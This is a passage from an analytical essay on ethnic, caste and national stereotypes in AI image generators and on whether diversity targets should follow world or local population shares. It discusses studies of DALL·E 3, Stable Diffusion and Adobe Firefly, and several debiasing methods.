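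The evidence of stereotype is much firmer. Across 800 pictures with lower-caste labels, Ghosh found no one in a collared shirt. In pictures of people at work, most of the default and upper-caste people sat at a desk or on a chair with a laptop or notebook. None of the lower-caste people had a laptop or notebook, and they were shown laying bricks, carrying sacks and sweeping streets. Employment statistics can't explain the lack of a single exception in 800 pictures, although many lower-caste Indians do work on farms.

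The two studies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 are a little hard to reconcile. In Ghosh's study, the default Indian resembled the upper castes, while focus-group participants looking at images of an "Indian woman" saw poor villagers. Evidently, the default can look upper-caste without looking rich. Viewers seem to have recognised the dominant group from festivals, food and dance, and inferred poverty from the background.

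Newer systems have the same problem. In 2025 MIT Technology Review found caste bias throughout OpenAI's products, including the GPT-5 version of ChatGPT and the video generator Sora, according to an extract on The Living Library. In *India ChatGPT perpetua i pregiudizi di casta*, Ciacci describes pictures of light-skinned priests for Brahmin jobs and dark-skinned people with brooms or in manholes for Dalit jobs. For the prompt "a Dalit behaviour", three of Sora's first ten pictures showed animals, according to *Why AI Caste Bias Is More Dangerous Than You Think*. Because these prompts name a caste, the results reveal stereotypes but are weak evidence of who appears when a prompt mentions only India.

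In *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) used 16 real Indian names in their prompts instead of naming castes. The names, which included Muslim and Christian ones, were of four kinds: some that people associate with upper castes, some with lower castes, some with surnames found in both, and some with no surname. In December 2025 they gave these names to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's original Nano Banana model, in prompts about eating, studying, working, praying, living in a neighbourhood and living abroad. For each of these six activities, they generated 16 images of individuals and 240 of pairs, for a total of 1,536 images.

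The generator showed a woman with a Brahmin name smiling in a clean, flowering street, and a man with a lower-caste name holding a broom in a dirty one. In one picture it added a sign for a "Bhangi Colony", which marks the area as home to a Dalit community that other castes have long confined to cleaning work. Hindu deities also appeared in the background of homes, schools and workplaces, and people wore the tika, a Hindu mark on the forehead, although the prompts mentioned neither.

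Singh and colleagues interpret the pictures closely and give examples without counts, so their study shows that a recent generator does these things but not how often. They also made only one picture for each prompt and pair, and another might have shown someone else holding the broom. Their larger argument is that caste works through relationships, such as who leads the prayer and who sits at the side, and that sorting individual faces into castes would miss this. Every caste could appear in its correct share of the pictures while the Brahmin still led every prayer.

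### How strong the regional default is

Two tests from 2026 give some idea of the size of the northern default, although neither looked at generated pictures. *Common to Whom?* (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions about Indian customs without naming a region. Choosing evenly would have given each region about 20%. The models chose Central Indian answers 24.7% to 28.8% of the time and North Indian ones 22.4% to 26.1%, mostly at the expense of the west and east. They favoured the Hindi-speaking regions but still often chose answers from other regions. The paper attributes this preference partly to Hindi's dominance among Indian languages online and to Bollywood. Image generators may exaggerate it, as they do with the gender balance of occupations.

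The other test, *IndicFairFace* (2026), used models similar to CLIP to pick the 500 most "Indian" faces from a geographically balanced collection. In several model families, nearly half of the faces came from five of India's states and territories: Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat. Small north-eastern states such as Nagaland and Mizoram supplied one to three faces each, and sometimes none.

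Nagaland is under-represented if every place should get an equal share of faces. But it has less than 0.2% of India's people, so one face in 500 roughly matches its share of the population. The over-represented places have about a third of India's people, so they exceed their share by either standard.

### Traditional dress in 206 nationalities

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, looked for one stereotype in images of people of 206 nationalities. Alsudais prompted DALL·E 3 to show them cooking at home, playing soccer, jogging, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. A later version of the study added Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model (Nano Banana Pro). Each generator made one picture per nationality and activity, and Alsudais labelled all 2,060 by hand.

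People wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of the pictures, most often when they came from the Middle East, North Africa or sub-Saharan Africa. That figure isn't an error rate, since a Saudi man in a coffee shop may well be wearing a thobe, a long robe. Pictures of people playing soccer or jogging in clothes they could hardly run in are harder to defend, and these too were linked with region and national income.

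Automatic scoring may reinforce stereotypes. Developers often use models such as CLIP to score how well a picture matches its prompt. Alsudais found that these models gave higher scores to pictures with traditional dress when the prompt included the country's name, and that the difference shrank or reversed without the name. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring pictures could therefore be selecting for the stereotype.

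Alsudais also read the prompts as rewritten by DALL·E 3. It had added "traditional" to 50.3% of the prompts for images showing traditional dress, and to 16.6% of the rest. The rewriting might have led to the traditional dress, or the image model might have drawn it anyway.

### What prompt revision adds

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues separated those two possibilities in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (September 2026). They wrote 280 short English prompts, such as "a couple" and "a family", on 14 subjects from housing to policing. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds worked on the list so that it wouldn't assume an American or western European setting. The team then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language people use there, producing versions such as "a lawyer in Finland" in Finnish. They used 31 combinations of language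 and place, in 15 languages, which brought the total to 8,960 prompts including the originals (280 × 32).

The team sent all the prompts to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and collected the pictures and the rewritten prompts. DALL·E 3 depicted an opposition politician in Australia as a suited figure in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground, and someone doing sport in Egypt as a runner passing the pyramids along the Nile.

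Two scores summarise the rewriting. The markedness score measures how far a place pulls the rewritten prompt away from the version with no place. A language model converts each rewritten prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is

1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₚ)

where *e*₀ is the vector for "a lawyer" after rewriting, say, and *e*ₚ is the vector for "a lawyer in Finland" after rewriting. If the two texts mean the same, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0. The team averages the score over all the prompts for a place. A high score isn't bad in itself, because a Finnish lawyer's surroundings should differ from those of a lawyer in general. The comparison between places is what matters.

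The flattening score measures whether the rewriting uses the same few words for a place regardless of the subject. Urman and colleagues first removed the names of countries, cities and landmarks, then identified words that the rewriting inserted often for one place and rarely for others. The score is

(prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Prevalence is the share of the inserted vocabulary that is distinctive in this way. Spread is the share of prompts in which the rewriting inserted at least one of the ten most distinctive words. For example, if prevalence is 20% and spread is 90%, the score is 0.55.

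The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. So when a prompt names no place, the rewriting already produces something close to an American scene. Finland, prompted in Finnish, had the highest score, 0.47, and the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. Part of this gap may come from language, because the American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline.

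Flattening was highest for Switzerland and Finland. Their ten most distinctive words, which included "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts, even on subjects such as advertising and politics. The vocabulary for other countries was just as recognisable, with pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico, and deserts and thobes for Saudi Arabia.

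DALL·E 3 refused to generate images for 72% of the prompts about politics in China and 50% of those about Russia, compared with under 17% for the English-speaking countries. Imagen did not refuse any of the prompts.

### Why the West against the rest is too simple

Finland and Switzerland, both rich Western countries, were the most flattened, while Romania was among the least flattened, with Germany and the United States. These results don't fit the contrast that discussions of cultural bias often draw between a well-represented West and a stereotyped rest of the world. Distance from the English-speaking world describes the order for markedness better, though not perfectly, since Germany comes just after Britain.

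The Swiss and Finnish lead depends on how the team combined prevalence and spread into one score, though the high spread for those prompts does not. Urman and colleagues say they chose the ordinary average over the geometric mean to penalise imbalance, but the geometric mean is the one that does this. For example, a place with a prevalence of 20% and a spread of 90%, roughly the Swiss pattern, scores 0.55 on the ordinary average, ahead of the 0.45 for a place with 40% and 50%. On the geometric mean it falls behind, 0.42 to 0.45.

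The score also doesn't measure harm, because it counts words and gives "chalet" the same weight as "desert". Few people abroad think less of the Swiss because of chalets, and many other pictures of Swiss people are in circulation. An image of a Dalit with a broom repeats a stereotype that employers and neighbours already use against Dalits. To rank countries by how badly generators portray them, we need to know how each stereotype affects people as well as how often it appears.

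### Testing whether the rewriting causes the stereotypes

Urman and colleagues then took prompts that GPT Image's revision step had rewritten and gave the original and rewritten versions to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev, two image models that have no revision step. The prompts were in English and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Since the same model generated both pictures in each pair, any consistent difference between them had to come from the rewriting. Another model described each picture, and the team compared the descriptions.

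Rewriting the prompts made the pictures more stereotyped. With FLUX, the Union Jack appeared in the descriptions of about 12% of British pictures made from the original prompts and 40% of those made from the rewritten ones. The share of Australian pictures with deserts rose from zero to 14%. Markedness rose significantly for all four countries with FLUX and for three of the four with SDXL.

India was the exception, because both models already drew Indian markers from the original prompts, including the bindi (a mark worn on the forehead), the dhoti (a wrapped garment for men) and curry. Rewriting the prompts added marigolds, rangoli floor patterns and the Taj Mahal. A company could remove most of the stereotyped British details by correcting the rewriting step, but for India it would also have to correct the image model.

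Four English-speaking countries are a narrow base, so the team added a case study of Switzerland. They compared images from prompts in German, French or Italian with images from the same prompts in English and from rewritten English prompts. Changing the language added unrelated objects such as billboards and stovetops, while rewriting the prompts added fondue and lederhosen. The rewriting therefore stereotyped the Swiss, partly with clothing that belongs mainly to Bavaria and Austria.

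The case study supports the causal claim outside English, but only for one country. The researchers also chose a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to do the rewriting, and ChatGPT may use a different model.

### Which groups the rewritten prompts name

Efforts at diversity also produced an unlikely family in one rewritten prompt. Given "a family", with no place named, DALL·E 3 described a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. This is nearly OpenAI's list of racial categories, with one person for each.

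Naming a country changed the list at least sometimes. DALL·E 3's ten most distinctive words for China included the names of six ethnic groups: Han, Uighur, Hui, Zhuang, Manchu and Tibetan. Its top ten for Cameroon included Fulani and Bantu. So when the team collected these prompts in January 2025, a commercial system was already varying people by local categories for some countries. None of the six Chinese groups is in the top ten words for China from Imagen or GPT Image, which the team tested more than a year later.

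None of the three did this for India. Its most distinctive words were ones such as "kurta", "sari", "rickshaw", "marigold" and "temple", and the top ten included no caste, religious community or mosque. This fits the Hindu default that viewers reported and suggests that the default begins partly in the text.

A list of names doesn't show how often each group appeared, or whether the image model could draw a Hui man whom viewers could tell apart from a Han man.

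## The case for one standard worldwide

DALL·E 3 varied the people in its images by local groups for China but apparently not for India, and users can't tell which countries it does this for. A global standard would replace this inconsistency with one diversity target for every user and place. OpenAI's 2022 aim of reflecting the world's population was such a standard.

### Reasons for a common rule

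Each large image generator is a single product with users in nearly every country, and people also see its images outside the user's country. A designer in Nairobi, for example, may be illustrating a textbook for pupils in Canada. If targets varied by place, the developer would have to guess whether to apply Kenya's or Canada's, which a common target makes unnecessary.

A single worldwide standard also fits the idea that everyone is owed equal visibility. If an Inuit woman has a claim to be shown as an ordinary doctor or parent, that claim is presumably as strong in Osaka as in Oslo. If every country saw pictures that matched its own population, most people would be represented mainly in pictures shown in their own countries.

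Outsiders can check one worldwide standard more easily than many local ones. They run a set of prompts, sort the people in the pictures into groups and compare the counts with the published target. A company with one target can't explain away a bad result as a local preference. Researchers are building tools for these checks, including one in *HoloFair* (2026) meant for systematic audits of demographic bias.

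The best argument for a global standard is that local opinion would leave some people out. If a company asks people in a country how they want to be shown, most of the answers will probably come from the local majority. Upper-caste Indians have long controlled how Indian media show Dalits, and some governments would prefer that certain minorities not appear. A rule from outside the country gives those groups something to appeal to.

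### The human-rights argument

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, give this last argument a principled basis, though they write about AI in general rather than image generators. Like many opponents of global standards, they object that Western researchers use Western data to address Western injustices, and that companies then apply the results everywhere. But they propose one set of values for all places rather than a separate set for each. They choose the values with the widest support they can find, those of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948.

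Article 2 of the Declaration grants its rights to everyone without discrimination. The grounds it lists include race, sex, religion, language, political views and property, and the list ends with "other status". Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that AI fairness research focuses on race and gender, which are prominent in American debate, and seldom deals with religion or language, which have equal standing in the Declaration. They also warn against relying on any one country's law, because it may not protect everyone in that country. Their argument therefore does not support applying a list of American racial categories to other countries.

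Prabhakaran and colleagues answer two objections to human rights that bear on a global standard. Cultural relativists argue that morality differs between societies. The reply, which draws on the political scientist Jack Donnelly, is that human rights are universal only in a limited sense, as a minimal response to threats that modern institutions pose to people's dignity in any culture. Other critics call human rights a form of imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western states have sometimes used them that way. But the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included members from China, Chile, Lebanon and India, and anti-colonial movements have since used human rights to resist outside intervention.

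These are good replies to anyone who thinks non-discrimination is merely a Western taste, but they don't justify a numerical target. A generated doctor isn't a real person, so leaving Sikhs out of pictures of doctors wrongs Sikhs only if it harms them, for example by affecting whom patients trust. Even if it does, Article 2 gives no way to decide whether Sikhs should appear in a seventh of the pictures of Indians, as one of seven religious groups, or in 1.7%, their share of the population. Prabhakaran and colleagues present human rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI, a baseline that people can build on in particular contexts.

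### Equal shares and world-population shares

A global standard can mean either of two targets. One is equal shares, where every group on the list appears equally often, and the other is world-population shares, where each group appears in proportion to its share of the world's population. They are easy to confuse because many generators' pictures show a large majority of white people, and both targets would reduce that majority.

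Comparing continents shows how far apart the two targets are. The population figures come from *All countries*, a table by the French demographic institute INED based on United Nations projections for 2026.

| Continent or region | Share of world population | Equal share | Equal share ÷ population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.6% | 16.7% | 0.3 |
| Africa | 19.1% | 16.7% | 0.9 |
| Europe | 9.0% | 16.7% | 1.9 |
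| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8.1% | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Northern America | 4.7% | 16.7% | 3.6 |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 16.7% | 29 |

If a developer switched from matching each region's share of the world's population to giving six regions equal shares, Asia's share of the pictures would fall from nearly three fifths to a sixth, and Europe's would almost double. Relative to population, people from Oceania would appear about 100 times as often as people from Asia.

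Anyone who argues that all are owed equal visibility has to say whether "all" means groups or individuals. Giving every group the same share of images treats groups as equals, much as the United Nations General Assembly gives each member state one vote. Setting shares by population instead treats individuals as equals, as a worldwide referendum would.

Population shares have the advantage of not depending on how finely the list divides people. If a developer merges several groups, the merged group gets the sum of their shares. But small nations almost disappear. By the 2024 figures in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), China would get 17.5% of the pictures, Norway about one in 1,500 and Fiji about one in 8,800. Equal shares would overrepresent small nations instead. If each of the 237 countries and areas the United Nations counts had an equal share, Niue, with about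 2,000 people, would appear as often as China.

### How developers can produce equal shares

Much of the technical work on fairer pictures of people has aimed to show different groups in equal shares. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) steered a trained model as it made each picture, without retraining it. Their system checks the prompt for words, such as "firefighter", that appear in a table of concepts with known biases. When it finds one, it adds two descriptions, "female person" and "male person". It picks one at random for each picture, then pushes the picture towards that description and away from the other at each step of removing noise. About half the pictures should therefore show women.

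Friedrich and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion with 150 occupations. The median share of women moved to within four percentage points of 50% for both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. "Dishwasher" was an outlier, probably because the word usually refers to a machine. The method requires the developer to know, define and measure every trait in advance, and the measurements covered only male and female appearance. But the developer could choose a split other than 50/50, such as 70/30 or one that matches the occupational statistics of the user's country.

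Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, changed the model itself. During fine-tuning, the model makes a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates which group each person belongs to. The training program draws a set of groups at random from the desired distribution, then assigns them to the pictures with the least overall change. It repeats this many times and averages the results to find the most probable target group for each picture.

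Suppose eight of ten firefighters look male and the goal is an even split. Roughly, the five who look most clearly male stay male, and the three the classifier is least sure about get "female" as their target. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the mismatch between the pictures and their targets, skipping any picture whose target is too uncertain. Other parts of the training keep faces realistic and the rest of each picture close to the original.

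Shen and colleagues measured bias as the average difference in frequency between every pair of groups. On 50 occupations they hadn't used in training, racial bias fell from 0.42 to 0.12. With four groups, the score can't exceed 0.5, so the original model was close to showing only one group. Gender bias rose slightly in the same test, from 0.67 to 0.74, and fell only when they trained for gender as well. The method can also produce unequal shares. When they set a target of 25% older people, they got 24.8%.

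They used four groups partly because the classifiers couldn't reliably tell apart some of the categories on their original, longer list. They therefore combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into a single group with a quarter of the pictures, all of which could show White people.

### Rewarding coverage of every group

A newer method, MultiMaxPO, comes from Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The difficulty is that no single picture can be diverse, so the program has to reward each picture for what it adds to a set:

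1. The generator makes 16 pictures for one prompt.
2. CLIP scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how closely the person resembles each group on the list.
3. For each group, the program finds the best score in a set of pictures. The set's total is the sum of these best scores.
4. Each picture gets credit for the amount by which it raises that total, and training makes pictures with more credit more likely.

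For a set of pictures *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, where *r*_d(*x*ᵢ) is picture *i*'s score for group *d*, the total is

*G* = Σ_d max_i *r*_d(*x*ᵢ)

In the simplest version, if the two best scores for "White" are 0.9 and 0.8, the first picture gets a credit of 0.1 for that group and the second gets none. A picture that scores 0.7 for "Black" gets a credit of 0.6 if the next-best score is 0.1. The full method averages these credits over many smaller sets drawn from the 16 pictures.

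This rule leads to equal shares because an extra picture of a rare group adds more than an extra picture of a common one. If a group has a share *q*, the chance that it appears at least once in *k* pictures is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. In a set of five pictures, raising a share from 2% to 3% increases that chance from 9.6% to 14.1%, while raising it from 50% to 51% increases the chance only from 96.9% to 97.2%. Onoda and colleagues prove that equal shares give the highest expected total when each picture belongs to exactly one group and all groups have the same weight.

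They tested the method on 200 occupations with 16 pictures each, using a Fairness Score that is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. The score rose by 0.22 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 on another generator, FLUX.1-dev, depending on the list and on which of three automatic evaluators classified the images. Image quality held up in both. In 16 pictures of underwriters, the original Stable Diffusion model drew eleven people classified as White, four as Latino, one as Indian and none as Black or Asian. After training, it drew two classified as White, five as Latino, three as Indian, two as Black and four as Asian.

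The improvement was smaller within individual occupations. All five racial groups appeared together in 19% of the 16-picture batches, up from 9%, but a perfectly even generator would include all five in 86%. The Fairness Score also favors one of the two global standards, since a set of pictures that exactly matched the world's population by continent would score only 0.47.

The method uses five racial groups (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino) and two genders. "Asian" means East and Southeast Asian, and "Indian" means South Asian. One of the phrases used to define "Indian" for CLIP is "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial people are not on the list, which Onoda and colleagues acknowledge is incomplete.

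### Who can be missing from a perfect score

The main objection to a fixed worldwide list is that a generator could get a Fairness Score of 1 on this one while drawing every South Asian as an upper-caste Hindu from North India. Bangladeshis told researchers that generators made them look Indian, and the training target would build in the same confusion. Because the score would be perfect, the developer would see no reason to do more.

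*Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how checking a short list of traits can hide an imbalance. The paper measures the largest gap in representation between the generated pictures and a reference set, across all the groups an auditor wants to check. For a handful of professions, Fair Diffusion reduced the gap from 1.18 to 0.27 when the researchers checked only gender. When they checked age and race too, the gap fell only from 1.89 to 1.32.

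MultiMaxPO could even make the pictures within a group more alike, because it gives the most credit to the one that CLIP scores as the clearest example. Those scores may be skewed. In *IndicFairFace* and Alsudais's study, models similar to CLIP favoured faces from a few Indian states and pictures with traditional dress. Training might therefore favour a woman in a sari over a woman in a suit, and the Fairness Score wouldn't reveal it. This is conjecture, but researchers could easily test it by sorting the "Indian" pictures by dress and region before and after training.

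### Can the list be lengthened?

Adding the missing groups works on a modest scale. When Jung and colleagues trained a model on gender, age and race together, the gap fell to 0.25.

The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined, though. Combining the Indian census's seven religious categories and three caste categories (Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and everyone else) with India's 36 states and territories and two genders gives 7 × 3 × 36 × 2 = 1,512 groups for one country. In its recommended form, MultiMaxPO needs more pictures per prompt than there are groups, so it would need over 1,500 instead of 16. A generator that produced every group equally often would still have to make about 12,000 pictures, on average, before each group had appeared once. Jung and colleagues mention a case in which 27 attributes produce more than seven billion combinations.

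But most of those groups come from combining traits, and an auditor can check religion, caste, region and gender separately with only 48 counts. Twenty-five pictures of upper-caste North Indian Hindus would look suspicious on religion, caste and region. Jung and colleagues' measure allows for this, since the auditor can limit it to one, two or three traits at a time. Checking traits separately could miss that a generator draws Muslims and female doctors but never a Muslim woman as a doctor. That limitation seems acceptable if it makes the audit workable, so the length of the list isn't a decisive objection.

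Getting the software to recognise the added groups is harder. MultiMaxPO can make a group more common only if the generator already draws it sometimes, so adding "Hui" to the list does nothing if no picture shows a recognisably Hui person. Caste is harder still, because a classifier would have to infer it from clothes, work and surroundings, and training would then reward pictures of lower-caste people with brooms and bricks, which generators already produce.

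If every group on the list gets an equal share of the pictures, a longer list also favours countries that it splits into more groups. If India had seven entries and Japan one, Indians would appear in seven times as many pictures as Japanese people. A developer could avoid this by dividing the pictures first among countries or regions and then among local groups, but the second step requires a separate list for each place.

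Somebody would have to write those lists, and so far researchers have mostly chosen their categories for convenience. Onoda and colleagues took theirs from earlier evaluations, and Shen and colleagues kept the ones their classifiers could separate. *FairGen* (2025) describes a way to reach any chosen distribution but leaves the definition of a fair one outside its scope. Jung and colleagues call the choice of reference population a main challenge. They mostly used a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age, and suggest national censuses or United Nations data as alternatives.

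The choice of benchmark can reverse an audit's result. When Jung and colleagues requested pictures of programmers of ENIAC, an early American computer whose programmers were women, Fair Diffusion produced almost equal numbers of men and women. Its gap from an even split was 0.03, but its gap from Google's image results, which mostly showed women, was 0.32.

Software could help find omissions, including groups that a developer had never considered. *RAIGen* (2026) describes a way to search for attributes that a generator seldom shows, without a preset list. A language model, GPT-5.2, names what the search finds. But a rare attribute may be an item of clothing, such as a hat, and not a group of people. A language model that can't tell a Tamil wedding from a Punjabi one also won't name the difference. People would still have to decide which of the attributes should get a share of the pictures.

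Article 2 leaves its list open by ending it with "other status", so a fixed list of five races expresses its principle poorly. An international body could maintain a longer list and hear appeals from groups it had left out. To learn which groups matter in India or Nigeria, it would have to ask people there, including members of groups that the local majority would rather not mention.

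## The case for matching the local population

A developer could take the target shares from each country's population instead of using one list for the whole world. For an underspecified prompt such as "a nurse", most pictures for Japan would show people who look Japanese, and pictures for Brazil would be as mixed as Brazil's population. This applies the representative concept of diversity with a separate reference population for each country.

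### Why pictures might resemble the place

The simplest argument is accuracy. A picture of a street misleads viewers if the crowd in it looks nothing like the people who live there. The American software company Adobe appealed to accuracy in March 2024, after its image generator, Firefly, had drawn Black soldiers in the German army of 1945. In a statement quoted in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024), the company conceded that such pictures were wrong and said it tests whether outputs "match the reality of the world we live in".

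A second argument is that people want to recognise themselves in pictures. Adobe's *Building with everyone is just building better* describes how a search for "Indian women at work" in the company's stock-photo library returned generic, repetitive pictures that didn't represent India's workforce. Adobe worked with FemLab, a research cooperative led by Indian women, to label pictures so that older women, disabled women and a wider range of jobs were easier to find. Adobe expected to earn more in India as a result. The project concerned photographs, but the same reasoning applies to generated pictures.

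Researchers can measure recognition by asking people. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), participants in different countries rated pictures of common things from 1 to 5 for how well they reflected their surroundings. Automatic scoring with CLIP was not an adequate substitute for these ratings. Census data can't replace them either, because a set of images can match the population's shares and still look wrong. One Korean-speaking Firefly user complained in 2024 that requests for a Korean woman returned a vaguely Asian face.

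Local matching also removes part of the foreign norm. It replaces the foreign reference population, but the developer can still borrow a list of races from abroad, in which case pictures of upper-caste Hindus alone could meet the target for India. The developer also needs population figures, and some countries, including France, don't collect official statistics on race.

### How Firefly uses location

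Firefly is the best-documented commercial attempt at local matching. According to Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*, an undated article about the generator's early development, Adobe assigns values to the distribution of race or skin tone in each region, so that a prompt such as "woman" returns people representative of the region where the user makes the request. Adobe doesn't give the values. Li (2024), in *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly*, a talk by an Adobe engineering manager, also lists separate debiasing strategies for different regions.

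In October 2023 an Adobe employee told users much the same, writing that Firefly uses the location in a user's profile to show people of similar ethnicity, and that naming an ethnicity in the prompt overrides this. Adobe pinned the reply in the forum thread *generating incorrect nationalities* (2024).

Adobe's developer documentation, *Firefly API (V3)*, describes the setting more precisely but doesn't mention ethnicity. A program that sends requests to Firefly can include a code for a language and a region, such as "en-US", and Firefly then biases the prompt towards content relevant to that region. If the code is missing, Firefly infers it from the user's profile and browser language, or defaults to American English if it can't.

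A forum reply from August 2025 mentions another signal, the location of the user's internet connection. Adobe doesn't explain which signal takes precedence when they conflict. For example, a Kenyan student in Berlin might have a Kenyan profile, a German connection and a browser set to American English.

Firefly may apply the regional values partly by rewriting prompts. *Why would it add things about race?* (dennis_2510, 2025) describes asking Firefly for a sign telling employees to wash their hands and getting signs with words such as "Asian", "latinx" and "Light skinned". A forum volunteer saw similar results and guessed that Firefly had added descriptions of people to the prompt, which ended up in the lettering.

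Adobe's *Migrating to the Image5 Model* still lists the regional setting as an option for Image5, which Adobe calls Firefly's latest model. But the guide doesn't explain how the setting affects the people in a picture, and Adobe's Firefly FAQ, updated in November 2026, doesn't discuss location's effect on them. The forum reply from August 2025 is the most recent direct statement that location influences ethnicity.

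Firefly users can also choose models from other companies. In November 2026, Adobe (2026) listed Nano Banana 2.1 and GPT Image 2.6 among its recent additions, and Firefly's assistant can select a model automatically. Adobe's regional values may not apply to those models, so two requests from the same user could follow different rules.

### What users have reported

Complaints on Adobe's forum show how local matching can go wrong, but not how often it does. In *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), an Adobe employee in Singapore reported as a bug that Firefly defaulted to the local ethnicity and offered no multi-ethnic option. Singapore has a Chinese majority and sizeable Malay and Indian minorities, so a set of images showing only one ethnicity wouldn't match the local population.

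In *Based on the location, the image variations are stuck at certain stereotypes* (2024), a user in Turkey described asking for "two people talking" and getting people in traditional Arab dress in front of a mosque. Changing the prompt to "two modern people talking in Izmir", a large Turkish city, produced two men in similar clothes. Most people in Turkey are not Arabs, so the pictures were stereotyped and also failed to match the local majority.

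The forum thread *P: Regional bias in images* (2024) contains similar reports from other countries. A Swiss user asked for stand-up comedians and got people dressed as cowherds, and pictures of offices had the Alps in the windows. Someone in Japan kept getting images of people in clothes from the Edo period, which ended in 1868. These details resemble those Urman and colleagues found in rewritten prompts, and suggest that a location setting can change the scenery and clothes as well as the people.

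Other users complained that the images didn't reflect the people around them. In *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, itsf999 (2025) wrote in German from an unnamed European country that pictures of groups mostly showed people of colour, although 99% of the user's clients were white. Someone replied that a VPN might be making the connection appear to come from another country, but the user wasn't using one. In April 2026, a user in Canada reported in *Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people* that nine of ten people were Asian, even after the user asked for a mix suited to Canada. No Adobe employee had explained the result.

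Posts like these can't give an error rate, since satisfied users have little reason to write and many posters left out their exact prompts. Location may not be the cause every time. In the Turkish user's thread, a volunteer couldn't get rid of hijabs until logging out and back in, so details from earlier requests may have carried over. But the European and Canadian reports are hard to explain if Firefly had correctly matched the user's country. Staff advised that naming an ethnicity would override the default, but several users wrote that this didn't work or that Firefly refused the prompt.

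A forum volunteer often tells people who complain that Adobe had three choices: make everyone look the same, put people from many places in every image, or show people who look closest to the user's region. The volunteer's signature in the newer copy of the regional bias thread makes clear that this isn't an official explanation. The three choices also leave out a mix in the region's own proportions, which a defender of local matching should want.

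### Which place is the local one

"Local" can refer to where the user is, where the scene is set, or where the audience lives. Often all three are the same, as when a bakery in Osaka wants a flyer showing its customers. They differ when a designer in Singapore makes a poster about a school in Kenya for a Brazilian audience.

| Meaning of "local" | Place | Who a proportional set would show |
|---|---|---|
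| Where the user sits | Singapore | Mostly Chinese people, with Malay and Indian minorities |
| Where the scene is set | Kenya | Almost entirely Black Africans, from dozens of peoples |
| Where the audience lives | Brazil | Mostly mixed-race and white people, with a sizeable Black minority |

If the designer types only "a teacher with her pupils", a system that relies on the user's location will match the population of Singapore, the least useful of the three countries. To be accurate, the poster must show Kenyan pupils, because it is about a Kenyan school. This would also avoid applying a foreign norm to the people portrayed. Brazilian viewers might recognise themselves more easily in Brazilian-looking pupils, but those pupils would make the poster false. The designer could instead show Brazilian donors elsewhere on it.

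In all the arguments for local matching, the user's location matters only as a way to guess the scene or the audience. The guess may usually be right, but it fails for people such as a Firefly user in Peru, who complained of getting traditional Peruvian dress and wrote that their work was often for other markets.

A better rule would use the scene's location if the prompt gives one, then the audience's location if the user has stated it, and the user's own location only if neither is known. This rule would have helped with the German soldiers, because the prompt specified both the place and the year. Firefly's developer interface partly supports this approach, since a designer's software could set the region to Brazil or Kenya. But the interface accepts only one region, so the software can't specify the scene and the audience separately. One user in Osaka proposed a switch to turn off the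 regional default.

Choosing Kenya as the population to match does not settle which groups to count. A list of races would put a Somali girl in Garissa and a Luo girl in Kisumu in the same category.

### Four pictures at a time

Even if a system identifies the right place and uses the right population shares, most users see only a few pictures, so a small group may not appear in them. According to Adobe's documentation, the developer interface for its third Firefly image model returns one to four pictures per request. If the system picks the person in each picture at random from the local population, a group with share *q* is missing from all *n* pictures with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. A group that forms 14% of the population would be missing from four pictures with probability 0.86⁴, or about 55%, and a group that forms 2% with probability 0.98⁴, or about 92%.

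| Group's share of the population | Absent from 1 picture | Absent from 4 | Absent from 20 | Absent from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 1% | Almost never |
| 14% | 86% | 55% | 5% | Almost never |
| 2% | 98% | 92% | 67% | 13% |

These shares are close to those of non-Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs in India. A user who got four Hindus therefore couldn't tell whether the generator matched the census perfectly or only ever drew Hindus.

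The developer could make each set match the population as closely as possible instead of picking at random. With four pictures, the closest match to India's religious make-up is three Hindus and one Muslim. No set would be all Hindu, but Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists and Jains would never appear. If the model returns only one picture per request, the closest match is always a Hindu.

### When present shares reflect past exclusion

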